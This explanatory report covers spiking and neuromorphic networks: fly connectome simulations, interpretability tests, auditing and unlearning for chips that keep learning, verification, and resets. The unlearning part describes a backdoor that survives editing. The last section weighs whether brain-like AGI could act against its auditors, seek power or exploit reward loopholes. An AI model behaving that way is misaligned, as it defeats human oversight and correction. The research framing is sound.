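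Some of the confirmed predictions were not obvious. Earlier work had linked one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, to an attraction to salt. The model predicted that they would suppress the feeding response to weak sugar but not fully suppress the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. The model also correctly predicted which of two groups of antenna neurons would strongly activate a grooming neuron. Both groups connect to it directly, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but only the group with 103 activates it strongly. When the team silenced three inhibitory neurons in the simulation, the other group could activate it too. This suggests that the inhibitory neurons normally prevent the second group from doing so, which the team had not yet tested in flies.

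The model leaves out electrical connections between neurons, hormone-like signals and differences between neurons' internal properties. It also has no activity at rest, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress unless the experimenter stimulates other neurons. This may be why the model missed a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by releasing other neurons from inhibition. Some results also depended on more than wiring. When the team treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, the predicted suppression by bitter taste disappeared.

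Wang and colleagues, who put the model on Loihi 2, repeated only the sugar experiment and compared the chips with the simulation, not with flies. Their version is therefore faster but adds no new evidence about the fly. The reference software took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second, about 350 times as long as the chips. At those speeds, silencing each of the 138,000 neurons in turn for one simulated second would take about a week in software and less than half an hour on the chips, not counting the time to change the network and read the results. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, the chips were only about three times as fast as the software. *FPGAFly* (2026) has since put a connectome of 166,700 neurons on one reconfigurable chip.

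In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied Shiu's parameters to the connectome of another fly's brain and nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working when they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs. Seven pathways passed. In general, a pathway could drive its target if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses. A connection in the escape circuit failed because it is partly electrical in real flies. It worked once the team added the missing electrical part by hand.

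The team also placed the network in a simulated fly body. With the real wiring, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources, compared with 18% with shuffled wiring. But a hand-written rule calculated each turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network's main contribution was one number that scaled the turn. When the team removed the brain region that produces this number and used a fixed value instead, the fly still reached every source in a smaller test. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that the wiring calculates the turn.

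The fly and lobster results are compatible. Most of the fly predictions concern which neurons can activate or suppress others, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate. The lobster rhythm depends on precise timing and on properties that wiring doesn't show. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a few neurons can reveal which one occurs. On a digital chip, the neurons' properties are stored numbers, so an investigator can read them as well as the wiring.

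### Why several explanations fit the same recording

Methods that break activity into features can give several equally accurate answers. Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 1. An investigator can describe this as three units of the pattern (1, 0) plus one of (0, 1), or as two units of (1, 1) plus one of (1, −1). Both pairs of patterns can reproduce every recording of these two neurons, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point about sparse autoencoders in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active features, which helps to select an answer but is an assumption about the network. Jonas and Kording chose six components for the microprocessor by hand because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret.

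Causes can be just as ambiguous. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C fires immediately afterwards. Four explanations fit the recording, but silencing A and B separately distinguishes them:

| Explanation | Silence A | Silence B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A drives C | C stops | C still fires |
| Only B drives C | C still fires | C stops |
| C needs both | C stops | C stops |
| Either is enough | C still fires | C still fires |

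### Planting a known mechanism

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. For a spiking network, an investigator could plant a mechanism and ask a colleague who hasn't been told how it works to find it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 neurons hold an item in slowly changing thresholds. If the colleague's method selects 25 neurons and 16 are correct, it has found 80% of the neurons that hold the item, and 64% of its selections are right. A random selection of 25 would contain 0.5 correct neurons on average. The method should also show that the item is held in the thresholds rather than the membrane potentials.

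Some of the test networks should contain no planted mechanism, to show how often the method finds one that isn't there. A planted mechanism is likely to be tidier than a learned one, so a method that finds it might still fail on a trained network. Spreading the mechanism over redundant neurons makes the test harder. Training the network further does too, but the investigator must then check that training has not changed the mechanism.

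### Comparing with shuffled weights

Shuffling a network can show whether a result depends on its learned or measured connections. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real weights.

The control has to preserve enough activity for a fair comparison. In a recorded run, Minnick and colleagues' shuffled wiring left only 2% of the neurons in one key region active, compared with 77% for the real wiring. A nearly silent region would fail at most tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which details of the wiring matter. Scaling the shuffled weights until the activity matched would be a better control.

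Shuffled weights also provide a control for heatmaps and named features, much like the random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

### Predicting an untried intervention

An explanation gains much more support from predicting a new experiment than from fitting old data. The investigator should write down what will change, when it will change and what will stay the same. The prediction should do better than a simple guess. For the microprocessor, guessing that an ablation would have no effect would have been right for about 45% of transistors.

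An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were remembering a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain area, activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing one side alone would not have shown whether that side recovered by itself or with help from the other. Together, the two results suggest that each side can keep the plan and restore it in the other.

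Permanent and temporary ablations can also produce different results. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect may come from disturbing other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. On a chip that learns, an investigator can separate the immediate effect from later recovery by repeating the ablation with learning switched off.

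Interventions can distinguish circuits that normally behave alike. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a rhythmic network shifts the timing of its neurons, which reveals how strongly they are connected. Predicting the size of each shift is a much stricter test of an explanation than only reproducing the rhythm.

### Repeating the analysis on a second copy

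Repeating an analysis on the same network tests the method, while repeating it on a copy trained from different random starting weights tests whether the explanation applies more widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in features between training runs among the problems of sparse autoencoders. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change while the larger sets of patterns they belong to remain similar. Different components can also carry out the same procedure in different networks, so an investigator should look for the same procedure in the second copy, not the same numbered neurons. The lobster simulations show that two copies may also work in different ways, and then each needs its own explanation.

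The two fly connectomes provide a test of this kind. In both simulations, sugar could activate MN9 and bitter taste suppressed the response. But in the network of Minnick and colleagues, MN9 stayed silent when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, the rate Shiu's team had used to calibrate the model, and fired only 1.9 times a second when that rate was doubled. Water alone activated MN9 in Shiu's simulation but not in Minnick's.

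Differences between the connectomes may come from the flies themselves or from errors in mapping them. In the newer connectome, the neurons involved in learning about odours have only about a fifth as many detected output synapses as in an earlier one, and the software may have missed some. On digital chips, an investigator can rule out errors of this kind by reading the weights of both copies exactly.

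## Auditing and correcting a system that keeps learning

An explanation of a network applies to the weights it had when the investigator tested it. If the chip keeps learning, the weights change, and both the explanation and any approval based on it can go out of date. Auditors then have to repeat their checks, and operators need a way to undo what the chip has learned.

### Why neuromorphic systems might escape audits

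Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems "resist all three modes of auditing". An external audit gives the system recorded inputs and examines its outputs. If the weights change during use, the next auditor may get different outputs, and tiny differences in weights can change how a whole network behaves. An audit of internals needs fixed, readable weights. An audit of documentation relies on records of the training data, but a chip that learns from its surroundings has no finished dataset to record.

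They identify three gaps in current regulation:

| What regulators rely on | What this assumes | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds | More training computation means more capability and risk | Event-driven chips perform few floating-point operations |
| Inspectable weights | Weights are fixed, and developers can share them | Weights change on the chip |
| Data records | Training ends before use, and developers declare the data | The chip learns continuously from its surroundings |

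### The law in late 2026

Only the EU's AI Act remains of the three binding measures that Kashif and colleagues discuss. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order in January 2025, and Canada's bill lapsed the same month when the parliamentary session ended. The US order had required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same threshold. Both count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so training a model on a chip that calculates in whole numbers doesn't automatically exempt it.

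The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

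The rules on weights and data that Kashif and colleagues discuss are in a separate part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. Whether they apply depends on what a system is for, not on how much computation went into it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, in some cases from August 2026 to December 2027.

The Act also provides for high-risk systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented it at the initial assessment. This lets a provider certify a system together with limits on what it may learn, whereas Kashif and colleagues write that audit and certification "become obsolete" when weights change on the chip.

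### Where the argument holds

The computing gap is small for large spiking models, because developers train them on graphics processors and can count the operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Converting the seven-billion-parameter SpikingBrain took about 150 billion tokens, or 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. The full count should also include training the original transformer, for which its developers reported using about 18 trillion tokens. That brings the total to roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, or 8% of the threshold.

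Kashif and colleagues' main numerical example is NorthPole, an IBM chip that ran a three-billion-parameter language model. It produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as Nvidia's H100 processor. The comparison favours NorthPole because it handled 28 sequences at once while the H100 handled one. The result also has little bearing on the thresholds, which count the computation used in training, because NorthPole was running a model whose weights were already fixed.

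Regulators could also directly count the operations a spiking network performs. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a shared set of tests for neuromorphic algorithms and hardware, counts "synaptic operations", the additions or multiplications that active units cause at their connections. In a test with spoken keywords, its spiking network performed about 73 million additions per recording, while an ordinary network performed about 8 million multiplications with additions. An addition alone takes less computation than a multiplication with an addition, but regulators can't safely assume that spiking networks perform few operations. The count also leaves out the work of updating each neuron and is not yet defined for analog chips.

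A small chip that learns on its own would never approach the thresholds. The million-neuron network described earlier, with 10 billion spike arrivals per second, would need about 32 million years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Yet such a chip may control a medical device or a vehicle. The threshold can't measure that risk, so regulation has to depend on how the chip is used.

The other two gaps also depend on the system. Many deployed chips run fixed weights, which developers can hand over like those of any other network. Even when a digital chip learns, its weights are stored numbers that software can copy. The weights on Intel's first Loihi are whole numbers, and an emulator has matched every spike of a test network run on the chip, although Kashif and colleagues cite Loihi among systems whose learning is difficult to record, freeze or reproduce.

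The argument is much stronger for analog devices, whose drifting values nobody can copy exactly, and for learning in the field. With a digital chip, an operator could log every input and later replay the learning exactly, but for a home microphone, that log would be a permanent recording of the household. The hardest case is a memristor chip that learns from unlogged sensor data, because an auditor can neither copy its weights exactly nor reconstruct how it got them.

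### An audit procedure

For a chip with readable weights, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze learning by switching off every rule that changes weights, thresholds, delays or connections.
2. Take a snapshot of all of these, along with the temporary traces that the learning rules use. Without the traces, learning would resume differently.
3. Run a fixed test set, starting each item from the same resting state, and record the answer to every item.
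4. Re-enable learning within limits, such as a list of weights that may change and a maximum change for each.
5. Freeze the chip and retest it after a set amount of change.
6. Keep the last version that passed, and return to it if a later one fails.

NeuroBench's keyword task is a useful model for the retests. A network first learns 100 words, then ten more in each of ten sessions, with five examples per word. After every session, Yik and colleagues test it on all the words it has been taught so far. Their spiking network scored 93.48% on the original words before the sessions, and a single audit before deployment would have measured only this. Its accuracy averaged 75.27% over the sessions and 57.23% on the new words alone.

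Recording every answer matters because an average can hide serious failures. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) tested a frozen network with 3.3 million parameters on 100 recordings of spoken commands, and on all 725,070 variants made by moving a single input count to a neighbouring 5-millisecond bin. Average accuracy was slightly higher on the variants (84.54%) than on the original recordings (84.00%). But 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had originally classified correctly had at least one variant that it got wrong, and five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes.

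Dikmen also found that changing the order of recordings within a batch altered 531 of 9,981 labels, because the software let neurons in the attention layers carry activity over from one recording to another. An auditor who ran the same test twice with the recordings in a different order could mistake a fault in the test for a change in the network.

### A worked example

Suppose a voice-control chip with one million weights adapts to its users' accents. The auditor has 1,000 test recordings, of which 100 contain the word "stop", and sets these rules before learning begins:

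- At least 930 of all recordings and 99 of the "stop" recordings must be correct.
- No more than 15 recordings that the original version got right may now be wrong.
- The chip must be retested once 10,000 weights (1%) differ from the last approved version, or after one day if that comes sooner.

| Version | Weights changed since last approval | Correct, all recordings | Originally right, now wrong | Correct, "stop" | Decision |
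|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 940 | 0 | 100 | Approve |
| First retest | 10,000 | 944 | 6 | 100 | Approve |
| Second retest | 10,000 | 951 | 14 | 95 | Return to the version from the first retest |

The second retest has the best total score, but the chip now misses one "stop" in 20. Under the rule about new errors, the auditor compares each version with the original because small losses can add up. If the auditor compared each version only with the previous one, six new errors at each retest would always pass, and 60 could accumulate after ten retests.

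Linking the retest to the amount of change means it comes sooner when unusual conditions make the weights change faster. With a threshold of 10,000 changed weights, a system in which 200 new weights change every minute is retested after 50 minutes, or after five minutes if a noisy room raises the rate to 2,000.

Kashif and colleagues propose a similar measure, the weight-change ratio, which is the number of changed weights divided by the total. Many chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule updates a synapse. An operator could publish the ratio without revealing the weights. The first version of NeuroBench doesn't include this metric, so developers would have to add it.

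The ratio does not reflect the size of each change or what the weight does. If 500 strong connections to the "stop" neuron fell to zero, the ratio would be only 0.05%. The auditor should set a second trigger for large changes and a third for any change to critical connections. Learned thresholds and delays need triggers too. Analog drift changes a weight without raising a flag.

Passing the test also leaves some uncertainty. A chip that misses 3% of "stop" commands would still get 100 out of 100 right about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 different recordings without a miss.

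Harmful learning can also affect users before the next retest. If the hardware has room for two copies of the system, an approved frozen copy can control the device while the second learns from the same inputs. The second copy takes over only after it passes the retest.

### Erasing a known memory

Returning to an earlier version undoes everything learned since, including what was useful. Removing a single memory is possible in a simple Hopfield network, because each weight is a sum of contributions from the stored patterns. To remove pattern A from a network of N units, the investigator subtracts its contribution:

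new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ − AᵢAⱼ/N

In the eight-unit network that stores A and B, this leaves weights of BᵢBⱼ/8, the same as if the network had stored only B. Recall of B improves slightly because A no longer interferes. When the network is in state B, the input that keeps unit 1 in place rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

The method can fail if the investigator doesn't know the pattern exactly. Suppose the investigator's copy of A has the wrong value for unit 1. Subtracting it removes A's contribution from the 21 weights that don't involve unit 1 but doubles it in the seven that do. A remains a stable state because unit 1 still receives an input of 1.625 in the right direction and every other unit receives 0.125. Larger networks tolerate small errors better. With one wrong unit in 1,000, only 0.2% of A's contribution to the other units' input remains, but with a quarter of the units wrong, half remains.

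Limits on the weights can also make a weight differ from the sum of its updates. If a weight is already at its maximum of 3 when storing A should add 1, it stays at 3. Subtracting 1 later to remove A leaves 2, although the weight would have been 3 if the network had never stored A.

Later learning makes a memory harder to remove. Suppose the network recalls A from damaged cues and stores it again each time at a fifth of full strength. After three recalls, subtracting A once still leaves 60% of a full memory. Other memories may depend on A without containing it, for example if the chip used A to decide how to label new inputs. To remove these effects exactly, the investigator would have to restore the snapshot from before A was stored and replay all later inputs without A, which requires a deterministic chip and a complete log.

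*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact way to delete training records with less computation, for a classifier that doesn't use spikes. The classifier's features are fixed in advance, and its output weights depend on the data only through sums, so deleting a record starts with subtracting its contribution from those sums. The classifier also labels images for itself and learns from those labels, which a deletion could change. The method therefore calculates how far any score can move after a deletion and rechecks only the images whose top label leads by less than that. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining apart from rounding.

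With hand-designed features, the classifier that allowed exact deletion was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. Features from a pretrained network raised its accuracy to 98%, but the deletion then didn't remove the influence of the data used to train that network. To do a similar check on a spiking network, an investigator would have to find every spike that the deletion could add or remove. This would require knowing each neuron's distance from its threshold at every step, which would mean recording every membrane potential.

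### Unlearning without an exact method

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained network. Most methods only approximate retraining without that data, and testing the network's outputs can't prove that a method worked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that for any network, someone could build another that produces identical outputs but still holds the deleted information in a hidden layer.

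They demonstrated the danger with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger survived in earlier layers, and the attack returned after one to ten further training steps. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images restored the attack. The same step had almost no effect on a network that had never had the backdoor. A chip that learns in the field may take such steps during normal use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare a network's hidden layers with those of networks retrained without the deleted data, which takes far more computation than checking outputs.

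Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, tried to combine deletion with continued learning. Their method scores each weight twice, by how strongly it affects the network's error on the data to keep and on the data to delete:

| The weight matters for | What the method does |
|---|---|
| Only the data to keep | Protects it from deletion and new learning |
| Only the data to delete | Resets it and makes it available for new learning |
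| Both | Changes it in a direction that increases error on the deleted data but, for small steps, barely affects the rest |
| Neither | Uses it for new learning |

The method needs examples of both kinds of data, and it protects the kept data only approximately. Vahedifar and colleagues warn that later learning may restore what an earlier deletion removed. They tested the method on conventional networks. Computing the scores on a spiking network would require surrogate gradients, which can give a wrong estimate of a weight's effect near the firing threshold.

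Work on spiking hardware is at an earlier stage. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, kept a network's main weights in memristors and put all later changes in a small digital add-on:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the table of memristor weights, and B and A are two narrow tables of digital numbers. For a 128 × 128 table, a rank-6 add-on has 1,536 numbers, compared with 16,384 main weights. The team used a physical 128 × 128 array to remove one person from a face recognizer that doesn't use spikes. In a circuit simulation, they removed one of five speakers from a recurrent spiking network. Updating only the add-on used about 255 times less write energy than reprogramming the memristors.

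After the deletion, the output layer's activity for the removed speaker overlapped with its activity for two others, so the network could no longer tell them apart. The original weights were still in the memristors, though. Lin and colleagues describe the result as suppressing a behaviour and offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

Deletion also conflicts with the audit procedure, because stored snapshots still contain the deleted data. Restoring a snapshot restores that data, so each deletion has to cover the archive too. Even if the operator later cleans every version properly, someone who kept copies from before and after a deletion could compare them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, an attacker with both versions could tell a deleted record from a kept one 89% to 98% of the time.

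### What formal verification can prove

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. An early example, *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, translates a network into equations and has a solver search for a counterexample. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* that methods for ordinary networks don't transfer directly, because spiking neurons behave differently and take different kinds of input.

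Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, show why a proof can be worth the effort. They converted ordinary controllers into spiking ones and checked whether the outputs stayed within a safe range. For a double pendulum, they allowed an average squared error of 0.4. With three time steps, the controller met this limit, with errors of 0.36 and 0.07 on its two outputs, but the solver found that the outputs could still leave the safe range. The team could prove the controller safe only when it used four steps.

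The main obstacle to verification is the number of possible states. In *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026) studied neurons that fire with some probability and rest after each spike. A single neuron had 18 reachable states, and a chain of four had 362,289. Rounding every weight to one of seven values made larger networks manageable, but it can change their behaviour. For example, a connection with a weight of 80 should trigger a neuron with a threshold of 80, but after rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the connection no longer reaches the threshold.

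In *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (2024), Seong, Kim and Ko reduced the search by letting each input neuron spike only once. With ten inputs and a total shift of at most one time step, there are at most 21 cases, which are the original input and those with one of the ten spikes moved one step earlier or later. The solver's running time still grew exponentially with the number of time steps.

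| Work | What it checks | Size reached |
|---|---|---|
| Zandian Jazi and colleagues | Probability that a neuron fires or stays silent | Estimated limit of 4 neurons in a chain, or 8 with rounded weights |
| Seong and colleagues | Same answer after small shifts in spike times | Mostly 10 inputs and 5 time steps |
| Kar and colleagues | Pixels that guarantee an output | One hidden layer of up to 128 neurons |
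| Dikmen | Every shift of one input count to a neighbouring bin | 3.3 million parameters, for 100 recordings |

Dikmen's network could be by far the largest because the check runs it on each variant instead of reasoning about all inputs at once. The check gives no guarantee for other recordings or larger shifts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) proposes another way to handle larger networks, which is to prove properties of small circuits and then combine them, with simulation for the largest systems.

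Learning makes verification harder, because a proof for one set of weights may not hold after the next update. Engineers could repeat the proof at every retest. They could instead prove the property for a range of weights and keep the weights within that range during learning, but the solver would have to check many more cases.

### Stopping, resetting and restoring

If a system fails an audit, the operator may cut the power, reset the network's activity or restore an earlier version. The effect depends on where the chip keeps its weights. Cutting the power erases weights held in SRAM, which digital chips commonly use, but not those held in memristors.

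| Action | Weights in SRAM | Weights in memristors |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze learning | Stay the same | Stay the same, apart from drift |
| Cut the power | Disappear | Remain, and may drift |
| Reset membrane potentials and spikes | Stay the same | Stay the same, apart from drift |
| Restore a snapshot | Return exactly | Return approximately |

Cutting the power stops both kinds of chip but can also destroy evidence. If a digital chip has learned in the field and then causes an accident, its SRAM may hold the only copy of the weights responsible. The operator should stop the device from acting, freeze learning and take a snapshot before switching off the power.

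With memristors, the harmful learning survives a power cut. Resetting the activity doesn't remove it either, because that clears only short-term memory. In the hybrid design of Lin and colleagues, a power cut instead erases the correction, which is in SRAM, and leaves the original knowledge in the memristors. If the chip restarts without reloading the correction from a saved copy, it may recognize the deleted speaker again.

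Restoring memristors is slow because the circuit has to write, measure and adjust each device repeatedly. Lin and colleagues needed about 50 cycles per device to bring the average error below 1 microsiemens, in devices with a working range of 10 to 80 microsiemens. At that rate, restoring a 128 × 128 array takes about 820,000 cycles. The operator should then rerun the test set, because many small errors can together change an answer.

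After the restoration, the operator should leave the chip idle for longer than its slowest known recovery time, then read the devices and run the tests again. A correct reading immediately after the restoration is not enough, because an overwritten pattern can come back without anyone rewriting it, as happened in the titanium dioxide memristors that Giotis and colleagues tested.

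## Judging whether brain-like design makes an AI harder to control

Audits and resets work only if the system doesn't act against the people who carry them out. That assumption is safe for a voice-control chip but less safe for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do almost any intellectual work people can. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether copying the brain would make such an AI easier or harder to control. Many of their arguments concern only hardware or only algorithms.

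### Brain-like hardware and brain-like algorithms

Brain-like hardware means neuromorphic chips and similar devices. A brain-like algorithm learns or decides in a way that resembles the brain's, and it can run on any suitable chip. Each can exist without the other:

| | Conventional algorithm | Brain-like algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chip | A transformer on graphics processors | Dragon Hatchling, with its Hebbian fast synapses |
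| Neuromorphic chip | IBM's NorthPole running an ordinary language model | Imam and Cleland's odour circuit on Loihi |

If an AI gives the same outputs on two chips, it pursues the same goals on both. The choice of chip then affects control mainly through how easily people can read, copy and stop the system, but a different learning algorithm can change the system's goals.

An algorithm can resemble the brain in some ways and not in others. Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues point out in *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (2024) that networks with the same kind of neuron can carry out different computations. Some features of the brain may also reflect the limits of biology. For example, spikes might be unnecessary in silicon because copper carries signals better than cell membranes do. A chip's use of spikes is therefore little evidence that an AI running on it will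 have human-like motives.

*Safety of Self-Assembled Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2022) makes the main argument about hardware. It focuses on nanowire networks, which manufacturers make by putting a drop of liquid containing tiny wires onto an insulating surface. The wires settle at random, so every device has a different layout. A voltage can form or break a thin metal filament where two wires cross, which changes how well the junction conducts. An investigator would have no wiring diagram and could take measurements only at the contacts around the network.

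Rager and Webster expected an external computer to train these devices. It would feed adjustable signals into the network alongside the data, use backpropagation to find the signals that give the right outputs, and then disconnect. The computer could also help researchers understand the network. In 2022 nanowire networks had mainly short-term memory, and engineers could not control their plasticity well enough for most AI uses. Rager and Webster said progress on either problem should increase concern. They also worried that cheap production kits would let hobbyists build the devices, making AI development harder for governments to monitor.

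They knew of no research on interpreting spike-based computing, although Kim and Panda had published their Spike Activation Map in 2021. Several methods have followed, but these methods need a record of spikes and often the weights too, and neither is easy to get from a nanowire network. The case for research on this hardware therefore still holds. Their larger fear, that an AGI might seek power as a means to its other goals, applies just as much to an AGI on graphics processors.

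### Steering a design that nobody fully understands

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines neuromorphic AI by its algorithm, as AI that borrows elements from biology without being fully realistic. Its builders might need to discover only a few more of the brain's basic principles, and could succeed without understanding why their system works. Bostrom compares this to copying a classmate's exam answers instead of working them out.

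| Path to AGI | What its builders do | Main safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical design | Work out intelligence from first principles | They have to understand the system, and might prove how it will behave |
| Whole brain emulation | Scan one person's brain and simulate it in detail | A faithful enough copy would keep that person's values |
| Neuromorphic AI | Combine brain mechanisms that they partly understand | It may lack both the proofs and the human values |

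The last row's two reasons for considering neuromorphic AI less safe than the other two come from *Neuromorphic AI*, a definition page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

Bostrom expects attempts at emulation to produce neuromorphic AI first and then a crude, distorted copy of a human mind, so emulation is not a simple alternative. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, adds that copying a person's values may require a more accurate emulation than copying the ability to do useful work. Developers might therefore stop once an emulation is useful but before it has the person's values. The summary also questions whether human nature is a good model, since people often behave badly.

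The fruit-fly simulation by Shiu and colleagues shows on a small scale how an incomplete copy of a brain can go wrong. When the team gave the neurotransmitter glutamate the wrong effect, the network still ran but lost the safeguard that stops a fly from eating harmful food when it tastes bitter.

Bostrom's objection also applies to today's leading language models. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text instead of deriving them from a theory, and cannot prove how they will behave. Bostrom made the same objection to methods that substitute computing power for understanding. His argument is therefore a reason to prefer a mathematical design, if one existed, but not to prefer a transformer to a brain-like system. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the view that it will be hard to prove properties of any type of AGI. It leaves open whether mathematical guarantees will ever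 justify trusting another design more than a brain emulation or a neuromorphic AGI.

Language models are also the best evidence that people can steer a system they only partly understand. A model asked to remove the memory leaks from a program will usually repair the code, although deleting all of it would technically meet the request. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, argues that this success won't carry over to brain-like AGI. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn mainly by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. Such a system looks for any solution that earns the reward, and a loophole can earn as much as the one its programmers wanted.

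The contrast is less sharp than Byrnes suggests, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement. But it shows why the learning algorithm matters more than the chip. A language model converted to use spiking neurons still gets most of its abilities from imitation, so experience with ordinary language models should largely apply to it. A reinforcement learner with the same spiking neurons could behave very differently.

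### Choosing the reward function

Byrnes believes that the central safety problem for brain-like AGI is its reward function, the part of the program that decides how good or bad each outcome is. In *Two subsystems*, a post revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, starts without knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives built in by evolution. These drives make pain bad, and they make food good when a person is hungry. Byrnes argues that compassion and the desire for justice also come from them, directly or indirectly.

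Programmers who copied only the learning subsystem would have to write a reward function themselves. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start to care about justice. With the wrong reward function, a brain-like AGI could become highly capable and still not care whether people live or die.

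One solution would be to find the drives behind human social and moral behaviour, edit them and install them in the AGI. Byrnes proposed this in *Two paths forward* (2022). He argued that raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough, since a child learns kindness from a family partly because the child already has social drives.

Nobody yet knows these drives well enough to write them as code. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience could make AI safer, explains that the brain's rewards have many components and change over a lifetime. Many also depend on the body's current needs. In a simple model, the reward for drinking is how much closer it brings the body to its ideal water level. Someone who is 0.8 litres short and drinks three half-litre glasses would receive rewards of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5 for the same action.

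Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a reward function from behaviour, but different functions can produce the same choices. Multiplying every reward by ten, for instance, changes no decision. Mineault and colleagues say that current methods work only for small problems and rely on assumptions that probably don't hold for people. The best-understood case of a learned reward is in songbirds. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire more when its own singing is better than expected and less when it is worse. Researchers know much less about the drives behind affection and parental care.

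Byrnes's evidence for simple social drives comes largely from rodents, in which small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control aggression, parenting and sociability. He expects the same of humans. He also acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists would reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right and evolution also built social knowledge into the cortex, copying the drives of the steering subsystem would not be enough to reproduce human kindness.

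### Whether human likeness makes behaviour predictable

In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues argued that likeness to humans could be an advantage, because people could use what they know about human drives to anticipate how a human-like AGI might go wrong and to plan its training. They also suggested that an AGI may need social drives to develop its full abilities, and that the same drives could make it friendlier. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes the main counterargument, that a neuromorphic AGI may lack the safeguards of an exact copy of a human brain.

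*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a later chapter from Jilk's team (Herd, Read and colleagues), looks more closely at one danger, that learning can change what an AI pursues. The AI's preferences may drift, much as people come to value money for its own sake. Its understanding of the world may also change, so that a fixed goal comes to mean something else. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting pets might decide that cows are pets. Programmers can stop preferences from drifting by fixing the goals in code, but this makes a change in understanding more dangerous, because an AI with one fixed goal has no other values to fall back on. A person who loses a religious faith, by contrast, often still values helping the poor, because that has become a goal in its own right.

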